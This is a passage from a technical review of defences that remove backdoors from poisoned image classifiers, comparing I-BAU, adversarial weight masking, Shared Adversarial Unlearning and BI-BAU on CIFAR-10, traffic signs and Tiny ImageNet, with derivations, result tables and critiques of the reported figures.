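4. The hypergradient is 4 + 1 × 2 = 6, the correct slope.

If the search had stayed at δ = 0, the direct gradient would be zero and would leave the model unchanged, but the hypergradient would still be 6. The correction is exact here only because the loss is quadratic. For a real network, it is an approximation. The formula for the response is strictly valid only once the search has finished, but at that point ∂H/∂δ is zero and the correction disappears. The formula also fails if the worst pattern lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising.

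For a CIFAR-10 image, ∂²H/∂δ² is a matrix with more than nine million entries. I-BAU uses an iterative solver, usually with five steps, to approximate the product that the update needs, so it never builds or inverts the matrix. It also saves memory by not storing every step of the search.

I-BAU was much steadier than the simple alternation. One update suppressed the BadNets backdoor, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. But I-BAU also replaced the algorithm that adds up separate perturbations with a direct search for one shared pattern, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the hypergradient.

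### What the theorems assume

The convergence theorem shows that the computed hypergradient approaches the correct one as the inner search takes more steps. It assumes that the loss, as a function of δ, has a single smooth peak and curves by at least some minimum amount everywhere. (The paper calls this "strongly convex", but finding a maximum requires strong concavity.) A neural network's loss may not have this shape. The theorem also covers only the accuracy of the gradient, so it does not guarantee that the backdoor will disappear.

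A second result asks whether a model that withstands patterns on the clean set will also withstand them on new images. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

error on new images with the pattern ≤ R̂ + 2B(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n)

R̂ is the share of clean-set images that the model gets wrong, or only narrowly right, when the pattern is added. B limits the size of the weights, χ limits the size of the images, and C is again the budget. The result assumes that the clean set comes from the same distribution as the new images.

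The equivalent bound for ordinary adversarial examples has an extra factor of √d in its middle term, where d is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55. Its absence from the bound for a shared pattern is a good theoretical reason to expect such a pattern to need fewer clean images. But the shared-pattern bound is still too weak to explain success with very few clean images, because at 95% confidence its last term alone is 0.37 with 100 images, compared with 0.05 with 5,000.

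A similar bound holds for neural networks and also tightens as the clean set grows. Consistent with this, the gap between training and test error on triggered images was 1.67% with 500 clean images and 0.35% with 5,000. Zeng and colleagues also found smaller gaps in wider networks. They say this agrees with their theorem, but the bound loosens as width increases.

### Results on seven attacks

The main experiments used a small VGG-type network, a poisoning rate of 20% and 5,000 clean images. Two of the seven triggers were Trojan patterns, and two were optimised to be invisible, one by changing few values (L0) and the other by keeping the total change small (L2). The "smooth" trigger avoids the high-frequency traces that some detectors rely on. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR.

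| Attack | CIFAR-10, backdoored | CIFAR-10, after I-BAU | Traffic signs, backdoored | Traffic signs, after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.9%, 98.3% | 83.4%, 12.3% | 97.7%, 99.2% | 99.4%, 3.3% |
| Hello Kitty blend | 84.8%, 99.8% | 82.3%, 13.0% | 97.4%, 99.9% | 98.9%, 5.0% |
| Invisible, L0 | 85.4%, 100% | 84.1%, 9.5% | 97.7%, 100% | 99.2%, 0.4% |
| Invisible, L2 | 85.3%, 100% | 83.5%, 7.5% | 97.6%, 99.9% | 97.8%, 0.5% |
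| Smooth | 85.3%, 99.2% | 83.5%, 18.3% | 97.9%, 99.9% | 99.0%, 0.2% |
| Trojan square | 84.8%, 99.7% | 83.2%, 9.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 99.0%, 5.1% |
| Trojan watermark | 84.9%, 100% | 83.6%, 3.4% | 97.8%, 100% | 99.4%, 2.6% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 86.4%, 85.0% | 80.3%, 10.5% | 97.1%, 95.4% | 99.1%, 0.0% |

Zeng and colleagues treat an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 as chance level, which is correct only if the triggered test images include the target class. By this standard, I-BAU removed most of the backdoors and clearly fell short only on the smooth trigger. Accuracy on traffic signs rose because the 5,000 clean images were new training data.

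Each of the six competing defences failed in at least three of the eight CIFAR-10 cases, either by leaving an ASR above 20% or by lowering accuracy by more than ten points. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons and then fine-tunes the model, beat I-BAU on the smooth trigger with an ASR of 9.4% but worked on none of the other triggers. The comparison depends on when I-BAU stops. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues reported its results at the point where its accuracy had fallen about as far as the best competitor's, a reference point that a real defender would not have.

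They also planted all seven triggers in one model, each with its own target class. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds to bring the average ASR down from 98.4% to 13.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. On traffic signs, the average ASR after I-BAU was 4.2%, and accuracy rose to 99.1%. The two Trojan triggers were easier to find than the others, possibly because a trigger made by optimisation is easier for a similar optimisation to find.

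Against single-target attacks, I-BAU took an average of 6.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 seconds on traffic signs to bring ASR below 20%. The next fastest defence took 45.3 and 79.1 seconds, so I-BAU was about 6.6 and 10 times as fast, less than the "more than 13×" stated in the abstract. Neural Cleanse took 385 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,865 on traffic signs, where it has to search all 43 classes.

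### When no single pattern fits

The objective assumes that adding one bounded pattern to any image reproduces the trigger. Few triggers fit this exactly. A white patch changes a black pixel by 1 but a light grey one by only 0.2. A fixed pattern can still produce the same patch by adding 1 to every pixel in it, if the software cuts off values above white. A blend also dims the original picture slightly, which a fixed pattern can't do, but the difference is small. WaNet fits much worse because it shifts pixels, which changes each image differently.

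The bound is easier to deal with. Zeng and colleagues tried L2 bounds of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20 on traffic signs with a Trojan watermark, whose L2 size was 8.7. They also tried having no limit except the valid range of pixel values. Bounds larger than the trigger worked, and even the largest did little harm to clean accuracy. They therefore recommend a generous bound, though they tested this on only one attack.

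I-BAU also worked on some triggers that break the assumption. On CIFAR-10, it cut ASR from 99.6% to 10.8% for WaNet and from 99.2% to 9.6% for an input-aware attack, which generates different noise for each image. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.8 points, respectively. This may be because different versions of a trigger act through the same internal features, so the search only has to find some pattern that activates them.

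However, these two results may not be reliable. Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 against WaNet and 0.1 in most other experiments, and a defender would not know which to choose. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, point out that I-BAU has no guarantee against sample-specific triggers. In their tests, the input-aware attack still succeeded 63.4% of the time after I-BAU.

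### Very few clean images

Zeng and colleagues reduced the clean set to 100 images in a test with the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10. I-BAU left an ASR of 4.0% and a clean accuracy of 76.9%, down from 84.9%. The nearest competitor, DeepInspect, had a lower ASR, at 1.1%, but also a lower accuracy, at 69.5%.

This result did not hold up well in a wider test. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, ran I-BAU against five attacks on two types of network, with a poisoning rate of 5%. With 5,000 clean images, it worked in almost every case. With 100, ASR ranged from 38.8% to 97.8% on ResNet-18 and from 18.9% to 93.6% on the small VGG network. Even the Trojan watermark on the VGG network, the case closest to the original test, had an ASR of 30.3%. Clean accuracy was four points higher than in the original test, so Chai and Chen may have applied I-BAU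 less aggressively, and they were also promoting a rival method. But the failures are too large and frequent for I-BAU to be a safe choice with 100 images.

The likely cause is that I-BAU can change every weight in the model. A hundred images give little information about which changes are harmless, so fine-tuning can damage the model's general accuracy before it removes the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats this as a problem of continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Such models tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but a defender wants the model to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

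### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen's method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), leaves the weights as they are and learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each of them. A weight of 0.8 with a multiplier of 0.25 becomes 0.2. The mask can weaken a connection or switch it off, but it can't strengthen one or reverse its sign, so a handful of images can do less damage. The objective is

min over m of [ α·L(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + β · max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(f(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ), y) ] + γ‖m‖₁

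where both losses are averages over the clean set. The mask is m, and Δ is a shared pattern like the one in I-BAU. The first term preserves clean accuracy, the second penalises sensitivity to the pattern, and the third pushes multipliers towards zero. The budget τ limits the sum of all the changes to pixel values. Its default, 1,000, is generous, since the Trojan watermark measures about 115 on the same scale.

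AWM runs in rounds:

1. Reset Δ to zero and take ten steps to raise the loss on the clean images. If Δ is too large, scale it down to fit the budget.
2. Hold Δ fixed and take ten steps to improve the mask. Keep every multiplier between 0 and 1.
3. Search for a new Δ against the masked model.

This plain alternation worked without a hypergradient, which suggests that the instability in Zeng and colleagues' 20 runs came at least partly from how they found the universal perturbation.

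In the hardest test on CIFAR-10, Chai and Chen used ten clean images, one per class, and varied them with random flips and crops. They compared AWM on a ResNet-18 with I-BAU and adversarial neuron pruning, an earlier method that perturbs a network's neurons to find the ones tied to the backdoor and then removes them. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR.

| Attack | Backdoored model | Neuron pruning | I-BAU | AWM |
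|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.8%, 97.9% | 60.4%, 32.8% | 60.2%, 97.3% | 76.5%, 9.0% |
| Trojan square | 88.3%, 99.6% | 68.3%, 13.9% | 45.4%, 96.3% | 78.3%, 10.7% |
| Trojan watermark | 88.0%, 100% | 50.4%, 35.5% | 57.8%, 99.9% | 74.3%, 8.7% |
| Invisible, L0 | 88.2%, 100% | 63.4%, 22.5% | 69.3%, 95.8% | 69.9%, 10.2% |
| Invisible, L2 | 88.5%, 99.9% | 67.1%, 76.2% | 63.5%, 89.4% | 76.6%, 10.6% |

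AWM reduced every attack's success rate (ASR) to about chance, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points. Chai and Chen call this a "minimal performance drop", which is true only compared with the other two methods. The loss was much smaller on traffic signs, where one image per class gives 43 images. There, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 1.7 to 5.4 points for the five single-target attacks, and ASR was at most 7.1%.

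With ten images, AWM also reduced WaNet's ASR to 7.5% on one lightweight network and 8.9% on another, although accuracy on the second fell from 93.8% to 74.3%. It failed in some cases, such as against the L0 trigger on the small VGG network, where the ASR was still 24.6% with 100 clean images and 45.4% with 50.

Most of the fall in ASR came from the mask rather than the search for a trigger. Chai and Chen first replaced neuron pruning with a soft mask on the weights, while the adversary still perturbed the network rather than the images. With ten clean images, this change alone cut ASR from 34.4% to 10.2% for BadNets and from 76.2% to 12.2% for the L2 trigger. Searching for a pattern in the images then raised clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points on ResNet-18, with little further change in ASR for most attacks. The pattern seems to help the mask preserve weights needed for the normal task.

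The defence's success also depends on which layer is masked. Chai and Chen tested this on an all-to-all attack on traffic signs, using 100 clean images and masking one layer of the six-layer VGG network at a time. The attack success rate was 3.3% when they masked only the first layer and 60.2% when they masked only the last. At least for this patch trigger, it was easier to block the signal early, before the network had combined it with other features.

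Because AWM looks for one pattern at a time, an attacker might try to defeat it with several triggers. Chai and Chen planted three in one network. With ten clean images, AWM reduced the triggers' success rates from over 95% each to between 10.3% and 16.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.8%. They suggest that once the mask has suppressed the strongest trigger, the next search finds the next strongest. They did not test an attack optimised against the masking procedure.

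## Which adversarial examples need to be unlearned?

An adversarial example can carry the backdoor only if the original backdoored model and the model under repair assign it to the same wrong class. Wei and colleagues based their defence, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), on this observation. In their tests on CIFAR-10, SAU cut the average attack success rate from 96.9% to 2.5% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. It failed against a warped trigger on Tiny ImageNet. Some repaired models also still misclassified most triggered images, although they no longer assigned them to the target class.

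### Three ways to mislead a model under repair

A defender with clean data can fine-tune a backdoored model on adversarial examples generated against it, as Mu and colleagues did. Many of these examples have no obvious connection to the trigger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) note in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that the backdoored models in Mu and colleagues' experiments never classified more than 61% of them as the target class. Training on the rest can reduce accuracy without weakening the backdoor.

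After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Tiny ImageNet model in this way for 100 epochs, the share of images whose predicted label an adversarial attack could change was 96.4 percentage points higher than the share whose label the trigger could change. Nearly all the errors left for the training to correct therefore had nothing to do with the trigger.

SAU keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and compares its answers with those of the model under repair. Suppose that the target class is "ship". An altered photograph that misleads the model under repair then belongs to one of three types:

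| Type | Altered photograph | Original model's answer | Repaired model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: both wrong, same class | Horse | Ship | Ship |
| II: only the repaired model wrong | Cat | Cat | Dog |
| III: both wrong, different classes | Truck | Ship | Car |

Only the horse image could show that the backdoor still works, because a working trigger makes both models predict "ship". The original model classifies the cat image correctly, so something other than the trigger misleads the repaired model. The truck image may well contain the trigger, but the trigger no longer produces the answer the attacker wants.

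Wei and colleagues call an example like the horse a shared adversarial example. A shared example need not involve the backdoor, since both models might also mistake a horse for a deer. At the start, the two models are identical and share all their adversarial examples, so the distinction between shared and unshared examples only becomes useful as the repair changes one of the models.

### The bound

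Write f for the model under repair and f₀ for the original backdoored model. Let D be the clean-set images that do not belong to the target class, and let D_s be those on which the trigger worked in f₀. Three shares of D matter:

- R_bd, the backdoor risk, is the share of images for which f(τ(x)) = y_t.
- R_adv, the adversarial risk, is the share for which some permitted change δ gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.
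- R_sub, the sub-adversarial risk, is stricter about images in D_s. It counts one of these only if some permitted δ gives f(x + δ) = f₀(x + δ) ≠ y. It counts any other image under the same condition as R_adv.

The argument assumes that the trigger lies within the perturbation budget, so that τ(x) − x belongs to S for every clean image. It then takes three steps:

1. Take an image in D_s on which the trigger still works. Both models assign τ(x) to the target class, which is wrong, and τ(x) is within the budget. The triggered image is therefore a shared adversarial example, and R_sub counts it.
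2. Take an image outside D_s on which the trigger works in f, although it did not work in f₀. The triggered image is an ordinary adversarial example within the budget, so R_sub counts this image too. Hence R_bd ≤ R_sub.
3. Every image that R_sub counts has at least one adversarial example, so R_adv also counts it. Hence R_sub ≤ R_adv.

Together,

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv.

In a made-up example, suppose D has 100 images and the trigger originally worked on 98 of them. After some repair, it works on only 3 of those 98. Shared adversarial examples exist for 20 of the 98, and ordinary ones for 95. The other two images also have ordinary adversarial examples. Then R_bd is 3%, R_sub is 22% and R_adv is 97%. Reducing R_adv to a safe level would mean making the model robust on almost every image, whereas R_sub is already much closer to the backdoor risk.

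A defender can't calculate R_sub, because that requires knowing the target class and the images on which the trigger worked. SAU therefore looks for shared adversarial examples on the whole clean set. Call the share of images that have one R_share. The bound survives in a weaker form. If the original attack success rate was 95% and the clean set has equal numbers of images from ten classes, Wei and colleagues' two approximations together give

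R_bd ≤ (10/9) · R_share + 5%.

The factor of 10/9 corrects for including the target class, and the 5% covers images on which the trigger originally failed. The defender can only estimate R_share, since PGD may miss shared examples.

The reasoning also applies to a single pattern added to every image, as in I-BAU, if the trigger is a fixed addition to the image. A defender could then look for a universal perturbation that misleads both models in the same way.

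### The search and the update

SAU alternates between finding shared adversarial examples and training on them. For each clean image, the search maximises

0.01 · ½[CE(f(x + δ), y) + CE(f₀(x + δ), y)] − JS(f(x + δ), f₀(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct class, so it grows as that probability falls. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models give identical class probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. Subtracting it favours changes on which the models agree. In the first round the models give identical probabilities for every input, so the search is an ordinary PGD attack.

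The standard version of SAU takes five PGD steps with an L∞ budget of 0.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is 51/255, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. Wei and colleagues chose it to cover as many triggers as possible. Models repaired with SAU remain highly vulnerable to adversarial examples of this size.

The update then minimises

CE(f(x), y) − 1[ỹ ≠ y] · log(1 − p_ỹ(x + δ))

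Here ỹ is the original model's answer to the altered image, and p_ỹ is the probability that the model under repair gives to that answer. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second term applies only when the original model's answer was wrong, and it penalises the model under repair for giving the same answer.

For example, the original model classifies an altered image of a horse as "ship". If the model under repair gives "ship" a probability of 0.9, the second term is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. If the update changes the probabilities to 0.1 for "ship", 0.1 for "horse" and 0.8 for "deer", the second term falls to 0.11, although the answer is still wrong. Ordinary adversarial training uses the probability of "horse" instead, so its loss would still be 2.30.

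The second term, which Dunnett and colleagues describe as correcting the label of the altered image, only moves the model away from the original model's wrong answer. Any other class satisfies the term. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but it does not ensure that triggered images will return to their true class.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

The main experiments used a variant of ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 10% and a clean set 5% the size of the training set (2,500 clean images for CIFAR-10). Each cell lists ACC, ASR and R-ACC in that order.

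| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Backdoored model | After I-BAU | After SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.3%, 95.0%, 4.7% | 89.2%, 1.2%, 88.9% | 89.3%, 1.5%, 88.8% |
| Blend | 93.5%, 99.9%, 0.1% | 88.7%, 14.0%, 53.2% | 91.0%, 6.1%, 64.9% |
| Input-aware | 90.7%, 98.3%, 1.7% | 90.3%, 63.4%, 32.7% | 91.6%, 1.3%, 88.5% |
| Smooth | 93.2%, 99.3%, 0.7% | 89.1%, 21.8%, 64.4% | 90.3%, 4.2%, 81.5% |
| Sine wave | 84.5%, 98.3%, 1.7% | 85.9%, 1.3%, 55.2% | 88.6%, 1.7%, 58.0% |
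| Sample-specific noise | 92.9%, 97.9%, 2.0% | 88.2%, 2.2%, 77.3% | 90.8%, 1.8%, 85.8% |
| WaNet | 91.3%, 89.7%, 9.8% | 90.9%, 3.4%, 89.1% | 91.3%, 1.0%, 90.3% |
| **Average** | 91.0%, 96.9%, 2.9% | 88.9%, 15.3%, 65.8% | 90.4%, 2.5%, 79.7% |

SAU's advantage in average ASR on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the input-aware attack, whose trigger differs from image to image. Without that attack, the averages would be 7.3% for I-BAU and 2.7% for SAU. The gap was much wider on Tiny ImageNet:

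| Attack (Tiny ImageNet) | Backdoored model | After I-BAU | After SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 56.2%, 100%, 0% | 52.7%, 98.3%, 1.6% | 51.5%, 0.5%, 51.2% |
| Blend | 56.0%, 99.7%, 0.2% | 52.7%, 93.0%, 4.2% | 50.3%, 0.06%, 25.3% |
| Input-aware | 57.5%, 98.9%, 1.1% | 50.6%, 56.1%, 24.9% | 54.1%, 0.3%, 42.3% |
| Smooth | 56.0%, 98.6%, 1.0% | 52.8%, 88.0%, 6.8% | 52.7%, 1.0%, 35.9% |
| Sample-specific noise | 55.2%, 97.7%, 1.7% | 52.5%, 74.8%, 14.3% | 51.9%, 0.1%, 36.4% |
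| WaNet | 56.8%, 99.5%, 0.4% | 54.4%, 94.9%, 3.9% | 54.7%, 85.8%, 10.4% |
| **Average** | 56.3%, 99.1%, 0.7% | 52.6%, 84.2%, 9.3% | 52.5%, 14.6%, 33.6% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SAU's ASR was 1% or lower for five attacks and 85.8% for the sixth, so its average of 14.6% is misleading. I-BAU failed against all six, including the BadNets patch, even though a fixed patch suits its single-pattern search. Wei and colleagues ran I-BAU with *BackdoorBench*'s default settings, which may not have suited this dataset.

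A later comparison supports the ranking but makes SAU look weaker. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* tested both defences on ResNet-18 with eight attacks, some of them not used in the earlier comparison. Average ASR after SAU was 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 22.0% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 33.8% and 46.5% after I-BAU. SAU also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points, compared with 0.6 in Wei and colleagues' tests. Even a low ASR may not last, since a little retraining on poisoned images restored many of the backdoors.

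The two sets of results differ most for the sine-wave attack. After SAU, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 35.2% in the 2026 comparison but 4.0% in Wei and colleagues' tests with the same type of network. The 2026 comparison poisoned less of the data, 2.5% instead of 10%, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because SAU cut ASR to 0.1% when Wei and colleagues poisoned only 0.5%. Both groups of researchers were promoting their own defence, so the true performance may lie in between.

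SAU was effective in several harder settings on CIFAR-10. In all-to-all attacks, it reduced average ASR from 84.5% to 1.6%, compared with 4.8% for I-BAU. When a model had two triggers with different target classes, it reduced the average ASR for each trigger to 2.4% or less. It also worked with poisoning rates of up to 50%, where the highest ASR for the three attacks tested was 4.6%.

SAU performed worse with very small clean sets. With 50 images, ASR was at most 11.6% for three attacks, but clean accuracy fell to 67–74%. With ten images, clean accuracy was only 44–55%. SAU retrains the whole model, so this agrees with the evidence from weight masking that a defender with very few images should limit how much the model can change.

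Wei and colleagues also tested SAU against an attacker who adversarially trains the backdoored model to make shared adversarial examples harder to find. SAU still reduced average ASR from 96.5% to 2.4%. But this was not a demanding test, because the attacker trained with a budget of 8/255 while the defender searched with 51/255. An attacker who knew the defender's budget could train with that instead, though the model would probably lose considerable accuracy.

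### What the search and the update each contribute

Either half of SAU can replace the corresponding half of ordinary adversarial training. Wei and colleagues tried all four combinations on Tiny ImageNet, with five runs of 20 epochs each. Each cell shows ACC followed by ASR.

| Search | Update | BadNets | Blend | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | SAU | 50.6%, 0.3% | 51.5%, 1.0% | 51.3%, 0.7% |
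| SAU | Ordinary | 37.2%, 0.3% | 38.4%, 1.8% | 36.7%, 0.2% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.1%, 28.6% | 53.2%, 69.2% | 52.6%, 68.7% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.7%, 2.5% | 46.4%, 38.0% | 46.7%, 13.7% |

The search for shared examples lowers ASR, bringing it below 2% in every combination that included the search, whichever update followed. The SAU update protects accuracy. After the SAU search, clean accuracy on the BadNets model was 50.6% with the SAU update and 37.2% with the ordinary update, which forces the model to classify heavily altered images correctly.

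The SAU update does little without the matching search. An ordinary attack often finds changes that mislead only the model under repair, as with the altered cat, and the second term of the update is zero for these changes. The model then learns mainly from clean images, which would explain why this combination had the highest accuracy and the worst ASR.

### Why WaNet survived on Tiny ImageNet

WaNet's ASR on Tiny ImageNet was still 85.8% after SAU, compared with 1.0% on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how much the warp changes pixel values. The largest change in each image averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, while the budget was 0.2. The bound assumes that the trigger fits within the budget, so it does not apply to most of the warped Tiny ImageNet images.

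In their July 2023 preprint, Wei and colleagues had called this assumption "quite mild", reasoning that attackers need triggers people can't see. But a change can be hard to see and still be large at individual pixels. If a warp moves a sharp edge between black and white by 0.35 of a pixel, a pixel at the edge changes by about 0.35 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but the picture looks almost the same.

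Size can't be the whole explanation, because SAU removed other triggers that were over the budget. The sample-specific noise trigger had an average size of 0.43 on Tiny ImageNet, and SAU reduced its ASR to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues varied the brightness of a BadNets patch, which gave trigger sizes from 0.31 to 0.67, and ASR was never above 1.6% after SAU.

SAU sometimes worked against WaNet even when the warp exceeded the budget. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and colleagues halved the budget to 0.1, which made the warp about 1.7 times as large as the budget. The ratio was the same in the Tiny ImageNet failure, yet here WaNet's ASR fell to 3.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced WaNet's ASR to 2.5% when the network was a VGG19 instead of a ResNet.

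A search can succeed without reproducing the trigger if it finds another change with a similar effect inside the network. In a BadNets model, Wei and colleagues found that the internal features of a triggered image were at a distance of 38.8 from those of a shared adversarial example and 80.6 from those of one that was not shared. For WaNet on the Tiny ImageNet ResNet, the search apparently found no such substitute among changes to pixel values.

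Searching for movements of pixels instead cut WaNet's ASR on Tiny ImageNet to 0.7%, but left ASR at 99.8% for the BadNets patch and 79.7% for the sample-specific noise. Wei and colleagues then built an ensemble version that, for each batch, uses either this spatial search or a search with an L1, L2 or L∞ budget, chosen at random. ASR was below 1% in all six cases they tried (three attacks on two datasets), and 0.15% for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet.

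They say the ensemble lowers accuracy by 1–2%, but in their table the drop ranges from 0.9 to 3.5 points, with the largest for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would probably accept this loss, since the standard version failed almost completely there.

Gao and colleagues had combined spatial and L∞ perturbations for the same reason, but they trained on the poisoned data. When Wei and colleagues tried this composite method on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 92.5%, and clean accuracy was 74.4%. With the ensemble version of SAU, ASR was 0.7% and clean accuracy was 88.2%. Much of the difference probably comes from SAU starting with clean images and correct labels, which composite training does not require.

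SAU also partly failed against the smooth trigger on Tiny ImageNet, cutting its ASR to 1.0% at a poisoning rate of 10% but only to 44.3% at 5%. One would expect the reverse if more poison made a backdoor harder to remove, and Wei and colleagues do not explain the result.

### When the trigger still causes mistakes

SAU's best result by ASR was against the blend attack on Tiny ImageNet, where the repaired model still assigned only 0.06% of triggered images to the target class. However, it classified only 25.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean images, so the trigger still made it misclassify many images it would otherwise have recognised.

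Part of the loss may come from how much the trigger alters the image. The attack used a blend ratio of 0.2, so the trigger replaced a fifth of every pixel value, which could make even a network that never had a backdoor misclassify the image. Wei and colleagues do not report how well such a network classifies the blended images. None of the six other defences they tested recovered the correct label for more than 17.3% of them.

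Other results show that the update is also responsible for low R-ACC. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG19 network, SAU reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch to 0.1%, and clean accuracy was 86.7%. R-ACC was only 32.8%, even though the small patch hides very little of the picture. Neural Cleanse, which fine-tunes with the correct labels, reached an R-ACC of 88.0% against the same attack. Against the input-aware attack on traffic signs, again with VGG19, R-ACC was 11.3% after SAU and 94.2% after Neural Cleanse.

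The horse classified as a deer shows how this can happen. Once the model stops predicting "ship", the second term of the update is nearly satisfied, and only the clean images train it to recognise the horse. This was often enough on the ResNet, where R-ACC was within a point of clean accuracy for the BadNets patch on both datasets, but often not enough on VGG19.

### A different rule for choosing examples

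The 2026 comparison also introduced a rival defence, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU). It treats an example as worth unlearning if the backdoored model assigns it to the target class but a clean model would still classify it correctly. A photograph of a horse with a trigger meets this condition. If the photograph were instead altered so heavily that any network would mistake the horse for a ship, it would not qualify, although SAU could count it as a shared adversarial example.

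*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* uses the model under repair as a stand-in for a clean model, which the defender doesn't have. Its search looks for image changes that mislead the original model and penalises those that also mislead the stand-in, whereas SAU's search rewards changes that mislead both. The method then trains the model under repair on the altered images with their true labels, using extra terms to protect weights that matter for clean images.

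The version that does not need to know the target class left an average ASR of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy was about two points higher than after SAU on both datasets. Against the sine-wave trigger, which SAU had handled badly in the same tests, ASR was 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 8.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

These results depend partly on knowledge that a defender would not have. The experiments used a learning rate five times as high, and let the search preserve less of the picture's content, for attacks whose triggers are hard to separate from the ordinary features of a class, such as the sine wave. The rule implies that triggered images should return to their true class, but the tests report only clean accuracy and ASR, so they can't confirm that BI-BAU avoids SAU's problem with wrong answers.

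## How much clean accuracy is lost, compared with other defences?

Repairing a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial examples usually lowers clean accuracy by about one to six points. Ordinary fine-tuning often lowers it less but leaves more backdoors working. Adversarial training on poisoned data lowers it more, by about 13 points for the composite method. These figures are uncertain, because the loss reported for the same defence can be ten times as large in one paper as in another.

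### Where the loss comes from

Ordinary adversarial training makes a model stop using some useful information. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a simple two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p. Many weak features each have mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average can predict y correctly nearly every time.

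An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that they all point to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so it is more robust but its clean accuracy is four points lower.

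A defender who only wants to neutralise a trigger need not lose this much accuracy. The adversary in the theorem pushes the two classes in opposite directions, whereas a fixed trigger changes every image in the same way. The model only has to ignore that one change. Suppose there are 900 weak features with η = 0.1, and the trigger affects nine of them. Averaging all 900 gives an accuracy of 99.87%, and averaging the other 891 gives 99.86%. Ignoring the trigger would reduce accuracy more if the trigger overlapped heavily with features the task needs.

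In practice the defender doesn't know the trigger and has to search for it. Many of the adversarial examples found this way are unrelated to the backdoor, and training the model to classify them correctly lowers clean accuracy, as the ablation of Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) showed.

A small clean set lowers accuracy further, because the model can overfit to it. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this with fine-pruning, which doesn't use adversarial examples. On models without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.79 points when the clean set was 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when it was all of the data.

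### What a repair costs when there is no backdoor

Papers usually report how much accuracy a backdoored model loses during repair, but some of that loss might occur in any model given the same treatment. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a "twin" of each backdoored model with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor, and applied the same defence to both.

The table gives the results for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned. The network was PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and the figures are averages over up to eleven runs. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activations. ANP is adversarial neuron pruning.

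| Defence | Points lost by the backdoored model | Points lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU reduce the twin's clean accuracy more than the backdoored model's, so most of the loss seems to come from the treatment itself. The backdoored models also started about two points lower, so they had less accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the difference between the two columns as the loss from removing the backdoor, because the gap in starting accuracy also affects it.

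The twin's loss matters to anyone who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution. If one model in ten had a backdoor, I-BAU would lower clean accuracy by an average of 5.5 points per model, and plain fine-tuning would lower it by 0.2.

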